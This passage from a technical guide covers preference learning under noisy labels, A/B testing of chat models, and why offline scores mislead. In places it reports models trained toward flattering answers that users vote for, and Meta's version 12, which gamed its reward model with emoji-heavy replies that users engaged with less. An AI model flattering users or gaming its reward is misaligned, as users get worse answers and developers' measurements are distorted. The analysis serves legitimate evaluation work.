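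- 20% of the time the label is wrong, and the loss is (0.8B − 0.2A) / 0.6.

The average is (0.64A − 0.16B + 0.16B − 0.04A) / 0.6, which is A. The corrected loss varies more from pair to pair, so training needs more pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many as DPO would need with clean labels, which is about 2.8 times as many when e is 0.2 and 25 times when e is 0.4.

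The unbiased loss also has a drawback when each pair appears only once, with one label. It adds e / (1 − 2e) to each pair's usual DPO gradient weight, so with e at 0.2 the weight never falls below 0.33. Every pair, including the mislabelled ones, therefore keeps pushing its margin up throughout training. Conservative DPO is safer in this respect.

IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared loss, (u − 1/2)², which is smallest when the margin u is 0.5 for every pair. If a pair appears many times and 20% of its labels are reversed, the margin that minimises the loss falls to 0.3. This margin is finite at any flip rate, and IPO doesn't require an estimate of that rate.

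Chowdhury and colleagues tested these losses on a GPT-2 model that completes film reviews. They built pairs in which a sentiment classifier rated one review clearly more positive than the other, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the average reward, where 1 is the most positive.

| Loss | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with correct labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
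| DPO | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Unbiased DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

This is close to a best case for the unbiased loss, because the errors were purely random and the researchers knew how many there were. For dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, they assumed that 10% of the preference labels were flipped. DPO improved a Llama 2 model's win rate over its SFT version by 45.8%, conservative DPO by 39.2% and unbiased DPO by 51.2%.

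On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues found almost no benefit from conservative DPO. Switching from DPO to conservative DPO changed the length-corrected win rate from 15.1% to 15.2% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 17.7% for Llama-3-8B. IPO scored lower than DPO on both models, at 11.8% for Mistral and 14.4% for Llama. When Pang and colleagues rescored IPO with a newer judge, it was well behind DPO on Llama and slightly ahead on Mistral. On this evidence, the unbiased loss is worth trying when random errors are common, but there is little reason to use conservative DPO or IPO to deal with noise.

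In a real product, the developer has to estimate the flip rate, e. If two people label a pair independently, their labels match with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 68% when e is 0.2. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time, which would imply that e is about 0.16 if every disagreement were a mistake. This estimate is too high because many disagreements are differences in taste. A developer who uses it would train the model as if users agreed with each other more than they do.

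### Why a shared taste for flattery survives

Suppose 70% of users prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one. If 20% of the votes flip at random, the accurate answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the votes. That is still a majority, and the unbiased loss recovers the true share, since (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 70%.

Systematic bias is harder to remove than random error. Suppose there are no random errors, but flattery adds 1 to the log-odds of a vote for the flattering answer. If the accurate answer would otherwise get 70% of the votes, its log-odds without flattery are log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85. Flattery lowers them to −0.15, so the accurate answer gets σ(−0.15), or 46%, of the votes and loses to the flattering one.

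More votes would only make the developer surer of this wrong order, and the usual remedies don't restore the right one.

| What the developer does | Support for the accurate answer in training |
|---|---|
| Uses the votes as they are | 46% |
| Uses conservative DPO with e at 0.2 | 48% |
| Uses the unbiased loss with e at 0.2 | 44% |
| Keeps only pairs on which three voters agree | 39% |

Conservative DPO weakens the mistaken preference for flattering answers over accurate ones but doesn't reverse it. The unbiased loss strengthens that preference by counting part of the support for the accurate answer as error. Keeping only unanimous pairs does the most damage, since three votes for the flattering answer are more likely than three for the accurate one. Dropping difficult pairs could have a similar effect, because once a model has learned that annotators usually prefer flattery, the pairs in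 which they chose the accurate answer have a high loss and the filter removes them.

To correct the bias, the developer has to measure it, for example by showing users pairs of equally accurate answers that differ only in flattery. If 73% choose the flattering answer, the bonus is about 1, and adding 1 to the accurate answer's log-odds in the original comparison restores its 70%. Users' votes can't establish which answers are equally accurate, so the developer needs experts or reliable automatic checks for that. The developer also has to repeat the measurement across topics, because the bonus may be larger when people ask about their own poem than when they ask about a tax form.

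## How is an A/B test of a chat model run, and how is it misread?

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the candidate model or the current one, so a difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the change under test. This reasoning fails if the arms differ in some other way, or if the team chooses its metric or end date after seeing the results.

### From hypothesis to decision

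Suppose a team has trained a character chatbot to ask more follow-up questions. Before the test, the team writes down a hypothesis, for example that people will chat on more days. It also chooses a primary metric, which decides whether the change worked, and guardrail metrics that must not get worse, such as response time, false refusals and thumbs-down ratings.

At Meta, Nie and colleagues randomly assign eligible users to a test arm or a control arm. Each arm typically gets 10% of traffic, a compromise between speed, risk and statistical power. A log records which users were exposed to the test, because people who never open a chat can't react to the model and would add noise. The team compares the arms over one week, which gives both the same mix of weekdays and weekend days.

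The last step is to decide whether to release the candidate. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft model that suggests edits while programmers type. Microsoft requires a candidate to achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant loss on any guardrail. The Copilot team recognises that this isn't enough, since a noisy test can easily miss a real loss. In the test of the released version, the amount of accepted text that users kept for at least 30 seconds changed by −3.3% (95% interval −8.9% to +2.4%). This fall isn't statistically significant, but the interval includes losses as large as 8%. A stricter rule is to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 2%, and release the candidate only if the whole interval is above −2%.

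### Breadth, depth and lift

Meta's first primary metric, engagement breadth, is the share of days in the week on which a user engaged with the characters, averaged over all users in the arm. If three users chat on seven, two and none of the seven days, breadth is 9/21, or 43%. The second metric, engagement depth, is total engagement, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who engaged at all.

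The lift is the test arm's figure divided by the control arm's, minus one. Both figures are uncertain, so Nie and colleagues use Fieller's method, which keeps every ratio r that is compatible with the data:

(test mean − r · control mean)² / (test error² + r² · control error²) ≤ 1.96²

Here "error" means the standard error of an arm's mean. If the means are 21 and 20 messages and both standard errors are 0.4, the lift is 5% and the interval runs from −0.5% to +10.9%. The interval extends slightly further above 5% than below it because the lift is calculated by dividing by the control mean, which is itself uncertain. The interval includes zero, so the test has not established a gain.

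These are Meta's results for the eight versions it released after the public launch, with 95% intervals.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 | 1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 | 2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | 4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | 0.1% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
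| 13 | 2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | 8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15 | 0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

In Nie and colleagues' own figures, six of the eight versions had a positive lift in both breadth and depth, although they write that seven did. Version 8 lost a little breadth and version 12 lost depth. Only four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains in both.

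### How depth can fall when nobody is worse off

Depth is a conditional metric because it counts only people who engaged, and the model can change who engages. Suppose each arm has 200 exposed users. In the control arm, 100 of them send 20 messages each and the rest send none. In the test arm, 100 users also send 20 messages each, but the new model draws in another 20, who send five each.

| | Control | Test | Change |
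|---|---|---|---|
| Users who sent a message | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Total messages | 2,000 | 2,100 | +5% |
| Messages per active user (depth) | 20 | 17.5 | −12.5% |
| Messages per exposed user | 10 | 10.5 | +5% |

A team that looked only at depth would reject this model, although nobody chats less than before. Accepting a model only because depth rose is a more dangerous mistake. If the two columns were swapped, the new model would have driven away 20 occasional users, yet depth would have risen by 14%. Meta's version 8 showed the same pattern, with breadth slightly down and depth up, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

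A team can fix this by also reporting messages per exposed user, because the model can't change the number of exposed users. Breadth is only a partial substitute. It counts days rather than people, so multiplying it by depth doesn't recover the total.

### The cost of rare signals

Some reactions are so rare that even a large product struggles to measure them. If a share p of responses get a reaction, the number of responses each arm needs is roughly

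n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the smallest change worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a true change of that size four times out of five. For the Love reactions on Meta's assistant, detecting a 5% relative rise, from 0.1% of responses to 0.105%, takes about 6.3 million responses per arm. A 28% rise would need only about 200,000.

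These figures assume that responses are independent, but some people send hearts all the time and most never do. If each user contributes m responses and the correlation between reactions from the same user is ρ, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many responses. With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the requirement from 6.3 million to about 12 million.

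Deng, Lu and Litz, in *Trustworthy analysis of online A/B tests*, warn that wrongly assuming observations are independent can lead to incorrect conclusions. Han and colleagues made this assumption in Meta's published test of models trained to earn hearts. They randomly assigned users but calculated significance as if each of the million prompts per arm were a separate trial. The model with a small weight on hearts earned 9.7% more of them, with a p-value of 0.034. If users sent five prompts each on average, a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same user would be enough to make that increase non-significant. The more aggressive model's 28% increase is much safer, because correlation would have to inflate the variance about ninefold to make it non-significant.

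The simplest remedy is to calculate one figure per user and compare the averages, as Nie and colleagues do. A team can check its method with an A/A test, in which both arms get the same model. About 5% of such tests should show a significant difference. Ignoring the correlation in the example above would raise that to 16%.

### Assigning by message, and unequal arms

Assigning models at random to messages instead of users yields far more units to compare, but it can attribute feedback to the wrong model. If the candidate gives a bad answer and the user complains one turn later, the complaint may count against the current model. Shopify describes the same problem in online shopping, where a customer sees version B in one session and buys in the next, under version A, so the sale is credited to A. In a chat, each model also has the other's earlier replies in its context and may copy their style.

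Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain that the choice of randomization unit affects both the user's experience and the metrics a team can use (*Choosing a Randomization Unit*, in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, 2020). A chatbot team that wants to know whether people come back has to randomize by user rather than by message, because return visits are measured per user.

A second fault appears when the arms are not the sizes the team planned. In a planned 50:50 split of 200,000 users, chance would cause a gap as large as 101,000 to 99,000 less than once in 100,000 tests. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) calls such a mismatch one of the most useful signs of faulty data. In a chat product, it could arise if the app logs users only after the first reply arrives. If the candidate model is slow, impatient users leave before the app logs them, and the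 test arm looks more engaged because only patient users remain. Logging users before the model starts to reply would prevent this.

When the arms of a test have the wrong sizes, the team can't trust any adjustment to the metrics until it has found the cause. In a talk published by VWO, a company that sells testing software, Kohavi showed the audience a recruitment-test question about whether to continue an experiment. The official answer was to continue, and 49% of the audience agreed. Kohavi's answer was to abort the experiment and debug it, because the arms had the wrong sizes.

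Test groups of the right size can still contain different kinds of people. Before relying on their test at T-Tech, Borovkov and colleagues used data from before the experiment to compare the two groups on traffic volume, how often cases went to a human, and how much operator time each customer took. They found no material differences. The same pool of operators handled difficult cases from both groups, so neither group had better staff. A chatbot team could run the same check on each group's earlier messages, active days and thumbs down.

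The T-Tech results also show why each arm needs its own concurrent control. The automated system used an average of 139, 105 and 150 seconds of operator time per customer in three separate tests, so comparing arms from different tests would have been badly misleading. In the third test, automation cut operator time from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds. The paper reports this as a 25% reduction, but the 37.5 seconds saved are 20% of the control arm's time and 25% of the automated arm's.

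### Stopping early, and searching for a winner

A team that checks its A/B test every evening and stops at the first significant result will often mistake chance for a real difference. If the two models are equally good and the team checks once a day for seven days, it has about a one-in-six chance of seeing a significant difference at least once, rather than the intended one in twenty. For example, the team could declare one model the winner because it happened to attract a few very talkative users the day before.

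One remedy is to fix the readout date and ignore significance until then. Another is to use a method designed for repeated looks, which requires stronger evidence at each look. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) cites one such method, the "always valid inference" of Johari and colleagues (2022). Stopping early is less risky when the reason is clear harm to users, because a false alarm only means dropping a promising candidate. Microsoft's Copilot team stopped four of its 24 candidates early, mostly for clear regressions.

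*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compared three-day and seven-day results for 286 pairings of a candidate with its control at Meta. The verdict (better, worse or unclear) was the same for 87.8% of them, and no significant gain became a significant loss or the reverse. Some agreement is expected because the first three days are normally part of the seven, yet about one verdict in eight still changed. Many of the pairings also shared an arm, so the 286 comparisons are not independent.

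Sharing a control is also a problem within a single test. If a team compares five system prompts with one control arm, and that arm scores low by chance, all five prompts look better by comparison.

Testing many metrics and candidates increases the chance of a false positive, as looking at the results every day does. The Copilot team measured 12 metrics for each of the 20 candidates whose tests ran to the end, or 240 comparisons in total. If none of the candidates had changed anything, about 12 of these comparisons would have been significant at the 5% level. The released version reduced dismissed suggestions by 10.1%, with a p-value of 0.045. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, giving 0.0042 here, so this reduction is no longer significant. An 11% fall in the time taken to display a suggestion easily meets the corrected threshold.

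Microsoft's Copilot team reports all this, and adds that choosing a winner by its test results can inflate its apparent effect. If a candidate wins partly by luck, the published figure includes that luck. The best remedy is to choose one primary metric before the test, then test the winner again on new users and report the second result.

### Novelty

Users may chat more with a new model simply because it is different. If a character starts telling jokes, people may spend a few evenings seeing what it will say and then lose interest. Regular users also sometimes dislike a change at first and later get used to it. A one-week test like Meta's can't distinguish either reaction from a lasting effect.

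The team can plot the lift by the number of days since each user first used the new model. A lift that shrinks every day suggests a novelty effect. The team can also check the lift among people who joined during the test, since they have no old version to compare it with, although they may want different things from long-standing users. For an important release, the team can keep a small group on the old model for several more weeks. T-Tech ran one of its three tests for 32 days and the other two for seven.

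### When the arms differ in more than the model

A faster model may win an A/B test even if its answers are no better. The Copilot team tested this almost directly by changing its speculative decoding, a technique in which the model checks a quick draft of its likely output instead of producing every token from scratch. With the same model but a less suitable draft, suggestions took 11.4% longer to appear. Users accepted 7.9% fewer of them, and the share of people who accepted suggestions on at least two days fell by 3.1%. The outputs also had 12.7% fewer tokens, so the delay may not explain the whole effect.

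A chat candidate could suffer the same handicap if it runs on fewer or colder servers during the test. The team should give both arms comparable hardware and use response time as a guardrail metric. If the candidate will also be slower after release, though, the comparison should include the delay, because users will experience it.

Changes to the system prompt or the app can hide the model's effect in the same way. When Microsoft replaced only the Copilot models, dismissed suggestions rose by 12.2%. In a separate test, Microsoft combined the same new model with four changes to the editor software, and dismissals fell by 10.1%. One of those changes stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form. With the model held fixed, that change alone reduced dismissals by 22.4%.

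Someone who saw only the second test might have credited the model with an improvement that came mainly from the software. A chatbot team that has rewritten the system prompt for a new model can avoid this mistake by testing four arms, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new prompt. Each arm then has fewer users, so the test may have to run longer.

Memory is harder to separate because many chatbots keep notes about a user or let old conversations continue, so the candidate starts with text that the current model wrote. Nie and colleagues found that a model in training picks up the emoji use of earlier turns, and a candidate in a live test may do the same. The test would then understate how different the candidate will be once the old text has dropped out of people's histories. Looking separately at conversations that began after assignment removes part of the problem,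 but saved notes may still carry over. Keeping each arm's new notes apart prevents the candidate's notes from reaching the current model when the test ends.

Users' experience in one test can also affect the next. If last month's bad candidate drove some users away, an arm made up of the same users will start this month's test at a disadvantage. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, an online guide based on the 2019 paper about mismatched arms, lists such carry-over effects among the reasons for unequal arm sizes. The Copilot team avoids reusing groups by drawing a new random sample for every experiment.

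### Feedback that leaks between the arms

An ordinary A/B test compares two frozen models, but a company that retrains within hours or days may update both during the test, using feedback from users in both groups. Suppose the candidate asks better clarifying questions, and users reply with unusually clear requests. If the current model also trains on those conversations, it learns some of the candidate's advantage, and the measured difference shrinks.

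Brennan, Lin and colleagues call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). They found signs of it in a large live test of a recommender system that gave some countries an algorithm promoting recently published content. Among the control countries, those whose earlier viewing overlapped most with the treated countries engaged more with the promoted content. Data from the treated countries had apparently influenced what the control algorithm recommended. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes the same mechanism. Both studies concern recommenders, and the size of the bias for a chat model is unknown.

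Freezing both models until the results are read removes the problem during the test. If the team wants to test continual learning itself, it can train each model only on its own arm's conversations. Both models then learn from less data, and the effect is worse for the model with the smaller arm. Brennan and colleagues therefore describe a design with two equal arms and a third group that keeps the current model but is left out of the comparison. Meta's two 10% arms would suit this design, provided that the control model didn't also learn from the other 80% of traffic.

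*BAFF* (2026), a study of advertising auctions, reports that training both models on the pooled logs is still standard practice. It proposes keeping the pooled logs but dropping entries on which the two models differ too much. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead weights each example by the predicted probability that it came from each arm. This may work less well for chat, because two language models often have recognisably different styles. With a good predictor, the other arm's replies would get almost no weight, which is close to splitting the logs by arm.

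The leak can also continue after the test. If the team pools feedback from both arms to train the next version, that version learns partly from conversations with a candidate the team may have rejected. If the team labels every logged reply with the model that wrote it, it can exclude those conversations or at least measure their effect.

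## Why do offline metrics and A/B results disagree?

Offline metrics score text, while an A/B test measures what people do over several days. The two disagree when the score rewards something users don't act on, when a new model writes answers the scorer can't judge, or when the test prompts differ from real traffic. Training makes the scorer's errors matter more because it pushes the model towards whatever the scorer overrates. Some disagreements come instead from mistakes in running the A/B test or from chance variation in its results.

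### What each offline metric leaves out

| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on held-out pairs | How well the implicit reward predicts the recorded preferences | Answers outside the pairs |
| Reward accuracy | How often the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward | Whether the model would write either answer |
| Ranking accuracy | How often the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability | Whether the model would write either answer |
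| Reward-model score | The average score of the candidate's own answers | The reward model's errors |
| Win rate, judged by a model | How often the judge prefers the candidate's answer | The judge's biases, and usually the rest of the conversation |
| Win rate, judged by people | How often annotators prefer the candidate's answer | Whether users would stay or come back |

Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy are easy to confuse. Suppose DPO raises the difference in log-probability between a chosen answer and a rejected one from −12 to −2. The pair counts as correct under reward accuracy because the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one, but as wrong under ranking accuracy because the rejected answer is still about seven times likelier.

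Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only metric that preference data alone can justify. They require a metric to rise with the probability that the judge prefers an answer, and to weight each answer by how often the model writes it and each prompt by how often it occurs. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the judge's preference probabilities, meets both requirements.

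The DPO loss on stored pairs fails the second condition. In a three-answer example from Xu, Fu and colleagues, a policy could reach the lowest possible loss while giving 90% of its probability to an answer outside the data. Fresh answers don't fully solve the problem, because the loss still measures how well the implicit reward predicts preferences rather than how good the answers are. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers to choose between saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

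That is good advice, but the proof does not cover the choice of judge or prompts. A win rate from a poor judge on unusual prompts meets both conditions and can still be a poor predictor of live test results.

Human judges are imperfect too. When Nie and colleagues compare two of Meta's character models, annotators chat with both at once and pick the better reply at each turn. The conversation then continues from one of the two replies, chosen at random, so that neither model's style dominates the history. This tests more than a single reply, but the annotators' job is to keep chatting, so their choices can't show when a user would have closed the app.

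### A model can rank answers well and write bad ones

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models trained offline gave the preferred answer a higher implicit reward in 60% to 70% of stored pairs. Models trained online did so in slightly less than half of pairs, yet they wrote better answers. Among the offline runs alone, the share of pairs ranked correctly had little correlation with win rate.

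Chen and colleagues found that, during training, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together while the model was close to its reference model, but in opposite directions once the model was far from it. Ranking accuracy may therefore help a developer spot a broken run early, but it is a poor way to choose between finished models.

Later work has found a similar weakness in accuracy as a metric for reward models. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only answers that the current policy generates. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers may therefore be misleading.

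*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of the policies they train. Eight strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them using PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model produced the best policy. The benchmark may still separate good reward models from bad ones, but this comparison can't show that because all eight were strong.

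Some newer benchmarks seem to predict the quality of the trained policy better. *R-Align* (2026) tests reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. On one benchmark, the share of correct choices correlated at only 0.366 with the quality of the resulting policies, while a score that also checked the reasoning correlated at 0.947. Part of this difference may be due to the narrow range of accuracy, since all the reward models chose correctly between 73% and 76% of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which measures how well reward models follow individual preferences, also reports a stronger link with policy quality than competing benchmarks.

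A model can get better at both ranking answers and writing them. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) trained four models on ranked lists of answers, and every method it tested made them better at recovering the order. For two of the older methods, seven of the eight AlpacaEval win rates against the original models were above 50%. In the eighth comparison, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model won 48.6% of the time, even though its ranking had improved.

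### Three links between a score and a live result

Li and colleagues describe an offline forecast as a chain of three links and recommend checking them in order, because work on a later link can't repair an earlier one.

One reason offline metrics and A/B results can disagree is that the classifier predicts whether a user will start a new session within six hours, while the live test measures engagement over seven days. A user might return within six hours because the first answer was useful or because it was wrong. Even a classifier that predicted this label perfectly could therefore favour a model whose users return to fix its mistakes.

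The second link, between the scorer and the candidate's behaviour, can fail because the scorer learns from conversations with earlier models, and the candidate may do things those models never did. Ordinary held-out accuracy doesn't test for this, because the held-out conversations come from the same earlier models. Meta's character team saw this effect when its reward models became clearly less accurate on later batches of data.

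Reward over-optimisation is the most serious failure of the second link. Tang and colleagues tracked win rates as models moved away from their starting point, and on all four datasets the win rate rose and then fell. This also happened in offline training, which uses no separate reward model. A fixed set of preference pairs is also an imperfect target that a model can fit too closely.

Chance errors in the score explain only part of this. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error follow bell curves of the same width. A candidate that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better. So a large offline gain should usually shrink in the live test, but it shouldn't become a loss. For a loss, training has to produce changes that raise the score but lower quality, such as emojis that the reward model scores highly and users find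 tiresome.

The third link connects the test prompts to live traffic. Suppose a candidate wins 60% of comparisons on coding and 45% on chat. On a suite with equal numbers of each, its win rate is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5%

If 90% of the product's traffic is chat, the win rate that matters is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 45% = 46.5%

The candidate looks better offline but is worse in the product, even though the judge made no mistakes. It loses overall whenever chat makes up more than two thirds of the traffic.

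A developer can correct this by weighting the results by traffic, but the weighted result is less precise. With 100 prompts of each kind, the margin of error grows from about 7 points to about 9, because the result now depends mostly on the 100 chat prompts. Weighting can't correct for kinds of conversation that are missing from the suite.

The right weights also depend on the live metric. Prompts drawn at random from the logs over-represent people who send many messages, whereas engagement breadth weights every user equally. A model that pleases only the heaviest users can therefore do well on these prompts but barely change engagement breadth.

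### Meta's audit of 489 comparisons

Li and colleagues tested how well one offline score forecast live results for a Meta assistant that holds long conversations and uses tools. The candidate and control models each wrote the next reply in 4,832 stored conversations. A classifier estimated how likely each reply was to bring the user back within six hours. The raw score was the difference between the candidate's average estimate and the control's.

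A second, calibrated score was a weighted sum of four inputs known before the live test. These included the raw score and whether the candidate was in a higher, lower or equal capability tier (a coarse label for how capable a model is). Meta fitted the weights to past experiments and then froze them.

The audit covers 489 comparisons of a candidate with its control, from 27 experiments. The first 286 comparisons, from 14 experiments, include data that Meta used to develop the score. The rest came after the score was frozen, in a batch of 90 from five experiments and a later batch of 113 from eight.

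Both the forecast and the live result could be "better", "worse" or "unclear", depending on whether an interval excluded zero. Precision is the share of the score's "better" and "worse" calls that the live test confirmed. Recall is the share of significant live results that the score called correctly. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (calls made + significant live results)

In the last 113 comparisons, 68 live results were significant.

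| | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| Live result unclear | 17 | 17 |
| Precision | 33.3% | 77.3% |
| Recall | 35.3% | 85.3% |
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

For the calibrated score, F1 is 2 × 58 / (75 + 68), or 81.1%. A wrong-direction call is the most harmful error, because it would lead a team to test a model that drives users away or to drop one that users like. The raw score produced 31 of these errors and the calibrated score produced none.

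The 113 comparisons provide less evidence than 113 independent ones would, because many share a control and three experiments supply 85 of them. If each experiment counts equally, F1 is 63.0% for the calibrated score and 16.0% for the raw one. The gap is still large, and calibration helped in all five experiments with more than one comparison.

### Where the improvement came from

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability tiers.

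| Candidate and control | Comparisons | Raw F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

All 31 wrong-direction calls were between tiers. The classifier made 57 of its 64 calls between tiers correctly in the first 286 comparisons, but only one of 54 in the two later batches.

In the batch of 90, the classifier rated 22 candidates from a different tier above their controls by a much wider margin than in most earlier comparisons, but engagement fell in all 22 cases. Eight of the earlier comparisons had similarly high scores, and the classifier predicted the wrong direction for six of them. An unusually high offline score was therefore already a warning sign before the later tests began.

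Removing the tier from the formula brought back all 22 errors. Removing the classifier instead left all 22 calls correct. In this batch, then, the tier did the useful work. An earlier test on 84 comparisons gave the classifier more credit:

| Information used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Tier only | 48.2% |
| Classifier only | 63.9% |
| Classifier and tier | 77.7% |
| Full calibrated score | 87.3% |

The headline figure of 81.1% is therefore mostly evidence that a simple fact about a candidate can correct a scorer whose forecasts are reversed. It is weaker evidence about close comparisons, because calibration added only 3.7 points between models of the same tier, and the gain ranged from 0 to 11.1 points when Li and colleagues resampled whole experiments. The live tests confirmed 25 of the 42 calls in this group and were inconclusive on the other 17.

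The score is still useful for deciding which candidates to test first. Meta uses it to choose which training checkpoints to test and which system prompts to promote. Most of those comparisons are within a tier, so 66.7% is a better guide than 81.1% to how useful the score is in practice.

On a shared set of 157 comparisons, the calibrated score reached an F1 of 72.4% and the raw score 55.0%. Five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, a mix of judge models and rule-based checks, scored between 0% and 46.7%. The figures for the two best of these five are approximate because the researchers had to read their win rates from screenshots.

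A team building its first forecast should expect more errors. Li and colleagues went back over 12 experiments and, for each one, chose a simpler formula using only the experiments before it. The resulting forecasts had an F1 of 72.8% and got the direction wrong 14 times. All 14 errors came in the first three experiments, when there were at most six earlier experiments to base the formula on.

The paper acknowledges that its analysis, including the split by tier, was chosen after the results were seen, although every offline prediction was computed before its live test. The data leaves out candidates that never reached a live test, so nobody knows how many good ones the score would have screened out. The paper has no results by language or user group, so a candidate that helps a small group might look worthless. It also states that "engagement is not user welfare" and that the score should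 never decide a launch. Meta withholds the weights, so outsiders can't check the calibrated score.

### Choosing test conversations that reveal a difference

A good test suite doesn't have to be a miniature of the product's traffic. Li and colleagues left out single-turn conversations and used a judge model to find turns where a weak assistant and a strong one would probably respond differently. A greeting rates low on this scale, and a request that depends on something the user mentioned earlier rates high. With 500 conversations chosen this way, F1 was 74.7%, compared with 59.5% for random sets of 500. (These figures use a different scoring rule from the main audit.)

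Continuing the conversations with a simulated user also helped. Scoring 1,000 conversations once gave an F1 of 68.2%. Continuing 250 conversations for three more turns each required the same number of scores and gave 79.8%, slightly better than scoring all 5,000 available conversations once. When the team continued the 1,000 conversations, F1 peaked at 81.9% after three simulated turns and fell to 76.2% after eight.

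The team chose these settings using the same 130 comparisons it used to measure the gains, so the gains are probably too high. On a broader set of 218 comparisons, three simulated turns raised F1 by 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. Longer conversations are worth trying, but this result doesn't establish that they improve the forecast.

Selecting revealing conversations changes the mix of conversations in the suite, which creates the same risk as in the coding and chat example. Meta's calibration partly corrects for this by using past live tests to estimate how a difference on the suite relates to a difference in engagement. A plain win rate has no such correction, so a developer who reports one should keep the traffic weights.

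### Version 12 of Meta's character model

Version 12 of the character model that Nie and colleagues describe is a well-documented case of over-optimisation in a product. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions had typically had win rates between 50% and 65%. In the live test, however, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

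Version 12's offline results included a warning sign, a win rate of only 43.7% on prompts from internal traffic (conversations with staff and contractors). Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had fitted the model too closely to the user traffic behind the reward model's training data, and had pushed it towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Emoji use had also jumped.

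User traffic is closer to live-test conditions than staff conversations are, so a team that worried only about representative prompts would have trusted the 70.7% and ignored the 43.7%. Here the second link had failed, and better prompts would not have fixed it.

Adding more scorers might not have helped either, because several scorers provide little protection if they all miss the same problems. Meta's models for predicting whether a user would continue or give a thumbs up agreed closely with the reward model, and their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

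Meta then decided to keep each new version's reward-model win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The team also treats a large gap between results on user traffic and internal traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, and engagement rose again.

The ceiling is a reasonable precaution, but it is based on one failure, and the measured fall in depth was small. Meta also took steps to reduce emojis after version 12, and these may have contributed as much to the recovery as the ceiling did.

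Another developer should check the 65% against its own live tests before using it. A win rate depends on how different the two versions are, and a large, real improvement in quality would raise it too. The gap between two sets of prompts is probably a warning sign that applies more widely, since a real improvement should usually show up in both.

### Why the Love model's forecasts were so much better

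Meta's model for predicting Love reactions was far better at forecasting live test results. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the Meta AI assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the Love reaction rate in live tests.

Predicting hearts was an easier task because the Love model was also trained on hearts, so its label and its outcome were the same. The character team's reward model was trained on which of two replies annotators found more engaging, but Meta needed it to forecast how much people would chat over a week. A heart is also a reaction to one message and depends heavily on tone, which a classifier can detect in the text. Whether someone opens the app on a given day depends on many other things. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

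The ten versions also had not been trained to earn hearts. They differed for other reasons, so nothing had steered them towards the Love model's mistakes. Version 12 had been trained with reinforcement learning to raise the kind of score on which it then did so well.

The Love model's forecasts remained fairly reliable even when Meta trained against it. Its average score rose by 18% for the model with a small weight on hearts and by 33% for the one with a larger weight, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The score overstated both gains but correctly predicted that hearts would rise and that the model with the larger weight would gain more.

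Ten models are also a small sample. If they were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta removed the numbers from the published chart, so readers can't see how large the individual errors were.

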